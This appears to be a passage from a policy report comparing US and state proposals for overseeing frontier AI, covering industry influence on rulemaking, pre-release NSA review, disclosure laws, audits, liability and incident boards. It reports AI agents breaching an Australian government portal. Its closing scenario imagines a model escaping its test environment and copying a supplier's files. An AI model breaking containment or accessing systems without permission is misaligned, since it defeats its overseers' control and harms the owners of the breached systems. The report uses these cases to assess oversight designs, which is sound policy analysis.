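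The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Trade groups cited research about as often as businesses did, but they cited legal sources 3.3 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal case to their trade groups. If so, the figures for businesses understate how much evidence the industry as a whole supplies.

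The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade groups.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Their results count against a simple version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm regulators with references. They are weaker evidence against Wagner's version, which concerns the volume and complexity of what companies submit. The study compared comments of equal length, which removes differences in volume, and left out appendices, where a company might put much of its data. A company that describes its own unpublished tests need not cite anything, and officials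 cannot easily check its claims, so few citations may be a sign of an information advantage.

The researchers acknowledge most of the study's other limits. They did not examine how commenters used each source, and they know little about what the cited websites contained. They could not test whether any citation influenced a regulator, because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. One of their statistical tables lists 26 dockets instead of 40. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, where they have a much larger advantage over other groups.

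### Do comments change rules?

Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to Tran and colleagues. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record they can defend in court. A final rule may therefore cite a company often without adopting any of the changes it requested.

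Two other studies find a fair amount of influence, though they count different things. *DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 cases in which a comment could be matched with a provision in the proposed rule and one in the final rule. In 13.8 per cent, the final rule used the comment's own wording, and in another 15.8 per cent it dealt with the concern in the agency's words. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4 per cent, and the rest showed no evidence of influence. A person checked a sample and confirmed 80 per cent of its cases of borrowed wording. Borrowing was more common in newly added provisions (26 per cent) than in amended ones (10.8 per cent).

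*When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, reports that agencies writing rules with large economic effects made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. They agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer language but to far fewer requests for policy changes.

It is less clear whether business has more influence than other commenters. Early studies found little sign that it does. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that agencies seemed to change final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. Later work by Susan Yackee and colleagues also found that well-resourced commenters had more influence. According to Tran and colleagues, recent studies that use software to analyse far more text find at best weak links between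 what commenters request and what final rules contain. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), on the Environmental Protection Agency, is one of these studies.

Part of the disagreement may be about measurement. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* counts individual duties instead of whole rules. But Fan and Yao point out that text matching of this kind cannot show when an agency has reworded a duty without changing what it requires. With so much rewriting, it is hard to say which edits came from a commenter.

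The distortion probably also depends on the subject of the rule. Rossi and Stack (2023) note that many rulemakings receive no comments at all from individual citizens or from groups representing workers, consumers or the environment. In those cases, even an impartial agency that responded to every good argument would move mostly in the industry's direction. A first federal rule on frontier models would attract plenty of critics, but a technical amendment three years later, changing how companies count training compute, might attract comments only from companies. Congress would be relying on amendments like that to keep the law current.

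### What people in AI policy have seen

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied the less visible channels in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by conducting 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. In 15 interviews, people said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda. Direct advocacy came up as an important channel in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Only one person mentioned flooding officials with information, the tactic that most concerned Wagner.

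Setting the agenda means influencing which questions officials ask. Interviewees said companies present regulation as a choice between safety and innovation, or warn that it would let China win a race. Companies also offer their own voluntary practices as a model for the law. California's SB 53 may be an example, because several developers had published safety frameworks before it required them. But legislators could equally have adopted a sensible practice after seeing it work.

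A former congressional aide said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, because they know more about those and can produce more statistics. A member of Congress who agrees to debate those details may lose without ever discussing how much risk is acceptable. Technical staff would help the member check the statistics, but someone would still have to notice that the company had chosen what to debate.

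Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed the outcome Stigler's theory predicts, in which companies use regulation against competitors. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might not have agreed on what a captured policy would look like.

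Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random or contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews also took place before Congress had a serious bill on frontier models. A larger project has since examined news coverage of major AI events for signs of industry influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the project identified 27 patterns familiar from industries such as tobacco and oil. News articles are a good source for listing tactics but a poor one for judging how often they work, because journalists have little reason to write about a lobbyist who failed.

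### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. Transformer puts the 2025 totals at $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google, and $6 million for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Meta spent more than twice CAISI's appropriation for 2026.

These totals include Meta's and Google's lobbying on competition, privacy and children's safety, and the disclosures do not show how much was spent on AI. The totals also leave out election spending by groups such as Leading the Future. Wei and colleagues cite a count of lobbyists working on AI by the campaign group Public Citizen. The number rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of those active in 2023.

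Money mostly buys time with officials. One interviewee said elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub. More meetings do not guarantee the result a company wants, as the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws showed. But an aide who hears a company's account more often than a critic's will probably remember the company's better.

### Who pays for the fellows

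Companies and foundations also help pay for some of the technologists who advise Congress. In 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It had already reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon's fellows. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook and had invested in Anthropic.

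Critics of one programme feared that company money might make aides go easier on the industry. Horizon's critics worried instead that its fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards catastrophic risk, and would encourage licensing rules that favoured leading developers. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views on long-term risk.

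That reply addresses deliberate bias but not the possibility that people who apply for such fellowships already think alike. But a fellow works for a member of Congress, who can ignore the fellow's advice. A former aide told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could mean that industry-funded experts protect the industry, or that they notice when a proposal would not work. Nobody seems to have compared bills that fellows worked on with similar bills they did not work on, so the argument is mostly about the funders.

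Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute supports the fellowships but would rather Congress hired such people itself. He told Transformer that Congress needs someone who can "help legislators understand what they're not being told". Biased funding would be most likely to do damage through omission, since a fellow can say only accurate things and still leave out what the funder would dislike. Publicly naming each fellow's funders would at least help colleagues judge the advice, because a listener who knows an adviser's bias can allow for it.

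Training for officials raises a similar question. The Foundation for American Innovation also helps run a network for senior policymakers, with dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Officials can learn things on these trips that they might not find in a report, but Kwak thought this kind of contact was also how regulators came to see the world as bankers did.

### The case for listening to companies

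A rule written without industry knowledge can be unworkable. The 1996 indecency ban depended on age checks that most of the internet could not perform, and the people running email services and newsgroups could have told Congress so. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* explains that the notice-and-comment procedure was originally meant to let agencies discover unintended consequences. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable.

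Dickinson thinks no legislature or agency could ever gather all the detailed, changing information needed to write a good rule on a specific technology. Since he also expects regulatory capture, he would leave most problems to general law, such as fraud and negligence. Legislators would then need less help from industry experts to write the law. But a judge in a negligence case would still have to know what a careful developer does, and many of the people able to explain that would come from other developers.

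Excluding AI companies would also give more influence to other groups with interests to protect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, and the education, healthcare and financial industries. Any of them might use an AI regulator to hold back a competitor. Their arguments could be sincere, since regulatory capture doesn't require corruption.

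AI companies also disagree among themselves. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia has lobbied against them. Officials can therefore test one company's claims against another's. But trade associations can hide these differences. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the appearance of industry consensus was the most powerful influence of all.

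Disagreement among companies is most useful on questions where their interests differ. They have less reason to correct one another about costs they would all bear, such as those of stricter audits or a broader duty to report incidents. A company may also support a rule because it already complies and its rivals do not. Knowing how a model works also gives a company no special authority on how much risk the public should accept.

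The Federal Trade Commission managed its dependence on industry knowledge fairly well in its 2004 study of a do-not-email registry, because it compelled internet providers to hand over data and hired independent experts. It reached the conclusion marketers wanted, but it published its reasons so that anyone could check them.

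## Can rules work without deep expertise inside government?

Some critics think that federal rules for frontier models would fail even if the country's best AI engineers wrote them. They argue that no regulator can gather the knowledge needed to write a good rule, and that AI changes faster than agencies can make rules. If they are right, spending more on expert staff would do little good, and Congress should look for rules that depend less on what government knows.

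### Guessing early or acting late

Dickinson draws his argument about knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. Legislators writing rules for self-driving cars could learn how the sensors work, but they would also need to know how people in each town drive, how much risk they accept and how they weigh convenience against safety. People often don't know these things about themselves until they have to choose. Dickinson, for example, did not know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house. He warns that when legislators act on guesses, "Error becomes law," and he thinks neither more experts nor better AI would solve this problem.

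He also points out that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, after a century of interest in the question, and doubts that legislators can do better with generative AI. But governments could set an alcohol limit for drivers without settling that question, because they only had to know that drunk drivers cause more crashes. A rule against catastrophic harm can be similarly narrow, though Congress would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Hayek's argument also fits frontier models less well than most of the economy, because a few companies hold much of the knowledge the government lacks, and Congress can require them to share it. It is harder to obtain knowledge that the companies lack themselves, such as which safeguards will work on the next model.

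The British academic David Collingridge described a related problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but cannot foresee its harms. Once the harms are clear, companies have invested, customers depend on the product, and change is expensive. The Communications Decency Act illustrates both problems. Its indecency ban was an early guess that the courts struck down, while Section 230 has lasted so long that businesses depend on it and Congress struggles to amend it. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than doing nothing. For AI, that would favour rules with revisable details.

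Koonin (2026), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts that government can regulate how Americans use AI but doubts that it can control development at the global frontier, partly because compliance is hard to verify. That difficulty is a serious objection to an international limit on training, but it matters less for a rule on American companies, because federal inspectors could examine their offices and records.

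### Two years of rulemaking

Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, made the argument about speed at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December 2026. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he questioned the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to develop, when the technology will probably look entirely different by the time the rule takes effect.

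The research group METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times during a two-year rulemaking, a 64-fold increase. If the best models could do an eight-hour task when an agency proposed a rule, they could do a 512-hour task, about three months of full-time work, when the rule took effect.

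The rate is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. Over two years, those rates would multiply the time horizon by about 295 and 13, respectively. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the 512 hours is not a reliable forecast.

Even at the slowest of these rates, a rule requiring a particular test would probably be out of date before it took effect. A duty to report serious incidents would stay useful longer, because it applies no matter how long the model's tasks are. Congress can also speed up rulemaking, as it did when it exempted export controls from the usual comment procedure.

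### Thierer, Ball and their critics

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wants Congress to legislate, but mainly to protect innovation. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he urged a House subcommittee to act promptly and to keep out "European-style regulation". He quoted a warning that "paperwork favors the powerful", because rich companies can handle it and others cannot. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock call his approach "permissionless innovation". Under it, government would enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards.

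The point about paperwork is a good argument against licensing every developer, but a weaker one against laws like California's SB 53, which exempts small companies from its heaviest duties. Existing law also has gaps. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who wants agencies to use the laws they have, told the December hearing that recent hacks by AI agents resulted from human decisions, since people designed the test environments and supervised the runs. He thinks the law can require those people to take reasonable care. But Johnson notes that the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes someone criminally liable only if they intended to gain unauthorised access. In many of these cases, no person had asked for a break-in.

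Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, accepts more regulation than Thierer does. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would make officials' work easier, because checking a company's spending is easier than classifying each new model.

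Ball objects to approval without published standards. In *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 Foundation for American Innovation post that also appeared in his newsletter, he argues that the administration had in effect begun licensing models. It had stopped public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Ball complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. That is partly a failure of expertise, since officials had to decide which models to release when they could not specify what a safe model was.

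### Review before release

The American AI Security Act would set up such a system by statute. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or a substantially modified version. They would also have to give the agency information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

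Each review would last 30 days, with one 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

The review is therefore most likely to fail because the NSA runs out of time. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, the NSA would receive 30 a year. At 30 days each, it would have two or three reviews under way on average, or about five if it extended them all. Rival companies often release models within days of each other, so the number would sometimes be higher. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same criticism of another framework, which would require CAISI to evaluate models but let developers release them if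 it ran late, so the requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to test.

Supporters reply that voluntary testing is weaker still. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that companies can quit such testing at any time. It proposes keeping any model that fails a review off the market. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that developers cannot predict all their own models' failures, so a government certificate would give false comfort. The objection is right about certificates, but reviewers do not need to prove that a model is safe. They would have good reason to delay a model if they found that it could break into a power company's network.

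The James Madison Institute is more worried about political power. China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after a model's release, but regulators gradually began withholding approval until they were satisfied with the model's safety and ideology. An American president who controlled releases could similarly demand concessions from companies. Gottheimer's deadline weakens the review against dangerous models, but it also limits this kind of abuse, because the government could not hold up a model indefinitely by leaving its review unfinished.

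This design needs the most expertise inside government. The NSA already employs cyber specialists with security clearances, but it would have to borrow biologists and chemists from elsewhere. It would also need people who can build new tests as models become too capable for the old ones.

### Public disclosure

SB 53, in force since January 2026, asks less of officials, who mainly check whether large developers followed the safety plans they published.

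New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along similar lines. The agreement removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

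A company can get around a disclosure rule fairly easily by writing a vague plan. If it promises to test "where appropriate", officials will struggle to show that it broke the promise. The government therefore needs at least a few people who can recognise an empty commitment. Outside researchers can help because the plans are public, but they cannot see whether the company followed them.

Incident reporting depends just as much on wording. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that Europe's reporting duty depends on how "serious incident" is defined. The institute values such duties because they alert regulators to dangers they would otherwise miss. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which excludes many incidents that would give the earliest warning.

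### Private audits

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any whose clients did badly. Officials would have to measure results but would not need to know how to produce them.

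Judging private regulators by their record could work for car crashes, which happen often enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose the government will accept a 0.1 per cent annual chance of disaster, but one private regulator's clients run a 1 per cent chance. There is still about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that ten years will pass without a disaster and the regulator's record will look perfect. Officials would have to examine its methods or study near misses instead, and both take expertise.

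Ball's version, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is voluntary. A developer that accepted oversight by a licensed private body would get protection from some lawsuits. The government would review each body's licence periodically but mostly leave its methods alone. *Liability for Misuse of Models* notes that Ball presents this as transitional, to be reconsidered once people know more about the risks.

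The Dispatch replies that companies would join only if they feared lawsuits enough, so improving liability law could undermine the scheme. It also warns that officials would have less reason to keep up with the technology. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, shares Ball's preference for markets but sees limits to them once governments treat AI development as a security matter and ordinary commercial incentives weaken.

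States have tried more modest versions. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Illinois passed its frontier model bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal draft appeared in June 2026. The bill adds outside audits to duties much like California's. California's AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed in 2025, would have an agency register AI auditors and collect complaints about them. Running a registry takes little technical knowledge, but registration would not prove that an auditor was competent.

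Writing for Google in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) proposes that an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight set standards for frontier models and verify audits. Because the audits would be voluntary, the plan would have the least effect on the companies that most need checking.

### Who judges the auditors?

Someone has to judge whether auditors are competent and reliable, and developers are badly placed to do it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers would be paying for their own supervision. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of risky mortgage securities paid them and they gave those securities top ratings. The conflict could be worse in AI because auditors would have so few clients. The Institute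 for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at this scale, government assessments might be faster and more independent than private ones.

Financial auditing offers a partial remedy. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect accounting firms. Its inspectors re-examine a sample of audits. In 2023 they found that firms had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed, though inspectors choose many audits because they look risky. A similar board for AI could retest a few models a year, or give several auditors a model with a known fault and see which of them found it. This would take fewer people than testing every release, but they would have to be at least as skilled as the auditors.

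Gottheimer raised a different objection at a Washington event in November, MeriTalk reports. He said outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a strong argument for testing weapons risks inside government. The lack of clearances is easier to fix, since hundreds of thousands of contractors' employees already hold them, although getting one can take months. Capacity is harder to build because auditors and agencies would recruit from the same small group of specialists. But many audit tasks need no secret information. An outside auditor can check whether a test environment was cut off from the internet, or whether a company followed its own plan, while the NSA tests for weapons risks.

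### Liability

Liability law lets companies, which know the most about their models, choose their own precautions, and makes them pay if they choose wrongly. Senator Blackburn's office says her draft would extend liability beyond developers to the businesses that deploy their products, and would include a right to sue under federal law.

Dickinson argues that courts already know how to deal with machines that nobody fully understands. Under an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without it. He cites lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, which a federal judge allowed to proceed in 2013 even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software fault. He also cites a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system as reasonable if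 it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing it. That might work for driving or medical diagnosis, but not for a catastrophe nobody has caused before, because there is no average to compare with.

If liability fails, the most likely reason is that the damage exceeds what the company can pay. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most 5 per cent of their losses. The developer would therefore have too little financial reason to prevent the damage. The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their judgement of a developer. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes on which to base their prices, and they would probably cap their payouts.

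Judges and juries would still need expert witnesses, and plaintiffs would need lawyers who could find the right evidence in a company's records. The main advantage of this design is that the government itself would need hardly any AI experts, but for the same reason it would have little warning of harm.

### Incident investigation

Investigators have an advantage over people who write rules in advance because they can start from something that has happened. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November 2026. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to examine major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board would have no regulatory or enforcement powers and would not assign civil or criminal liability.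 ExecutiveGov reports that the board would need a majority vote to open a case and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

The National Transportation Safety Board has long investigated air crashes in a similar way. Keeping investigation separate from punishment encourages people to talk. A fairly small team of engineers and forensic specialists can handle a few important cases. A companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would have CISA pilot a programme to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories.

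The board could easily fail for lack of evidence or political support. Its predecessor, the Cyber Safety Review Board, could not compel anyone to testify. The Trump administration dismissed that board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hackers' break-ins at American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators later asked for its return, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

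Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a stronger board, with five members confirmed by the Senate, its own technical staff and the power to issue subpoenas. It would also study near misses. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them.

Subpoenas matter because companies now largely control what outsiders learn about such incidents. For example, Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government statistics portal in June and that OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell his government until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox.

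### A model escapes two weeks before release

Suppose a large California developer plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March, during a test of its hacking skills, the model escapes through a fault in the test environment and copies files from a supplier's server. Nobody is hurt, and the engineers notice on 3 March. Suppose also that each law or proposal is in force and that the company complies with it.

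| Design | Who learns of the escape | Who can act | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, if the company tells it or its reviewers find out | The NSA | Before release; it could extend its review to 14 April |
| SB 53 | Perhaps no official; otherwise the state emergency office by 18 March | California's attorney general, if the company broke the law | Months or years after release |
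| RAISE Act | The state's AI office by 6 March, if the escape counts as an incident | New York's attorney general, if the company broke the law | Months or years after release |
| Half-yearly private audit | The auditor, up to six months later | The auditor or the agency that licenses it | Usually after release |
| Liability | The supplier, if it notices or the company tells it | A court | Possibly weeks for an emergency order; years for damages |
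| ROOT CAUSE Act | The board, through the company or the press | The board, which can only recommend changes | Probably many months |

The NSA would be in the best position. To meet a 15 March release date, the company would have had to submit the model by 13 February, so the review would be about half finished when the model escaped. An unplanned break-in would be strong evidence of dangerous cyber skills, and the NSA could recommend better safeguards before release. But its review covers only release, so the company could keep running the model internally, as it was doing when the model escaped.

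California's emergency office might never hear about the escape. If nobody was injured, it would probably count as an incident only if the model had also used deception against the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If it did count, the 15-day reporting deadline would fall three days after release. New York's deadline is shorter, but its definition of an incident largely follows California's and may exclude the same escape.

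A private auditor working in the company's offices could learn of the escape the same day the engineers did. The auditor could withdraw the company's certificate, but that could stop the release only if the law required the company to have one. An insurer might also learn of the escape quickly, since policies usually require prompt notice, and could threaten to withdraw cover.

Two other federal bills would let officials intervene directly. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but the bill's exemption for structured testing might cover this escape. The FRONTIER Act also provides for emergency orders and 72-hour reports, though the company could dispute whether one escape was a "loss of control".

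Congress could fill most of these gaps by requiring companies to report any model's escape from a test environment within 72 hours, even if it did no harm, and by letting the agency delay the model's release and internal use for a limited time. The agency would not have to predict which skills will be dangerous in two years, but it would still need a few people, on call on weekends, who could read the model's logs and tell whether the company had fixed the fault.
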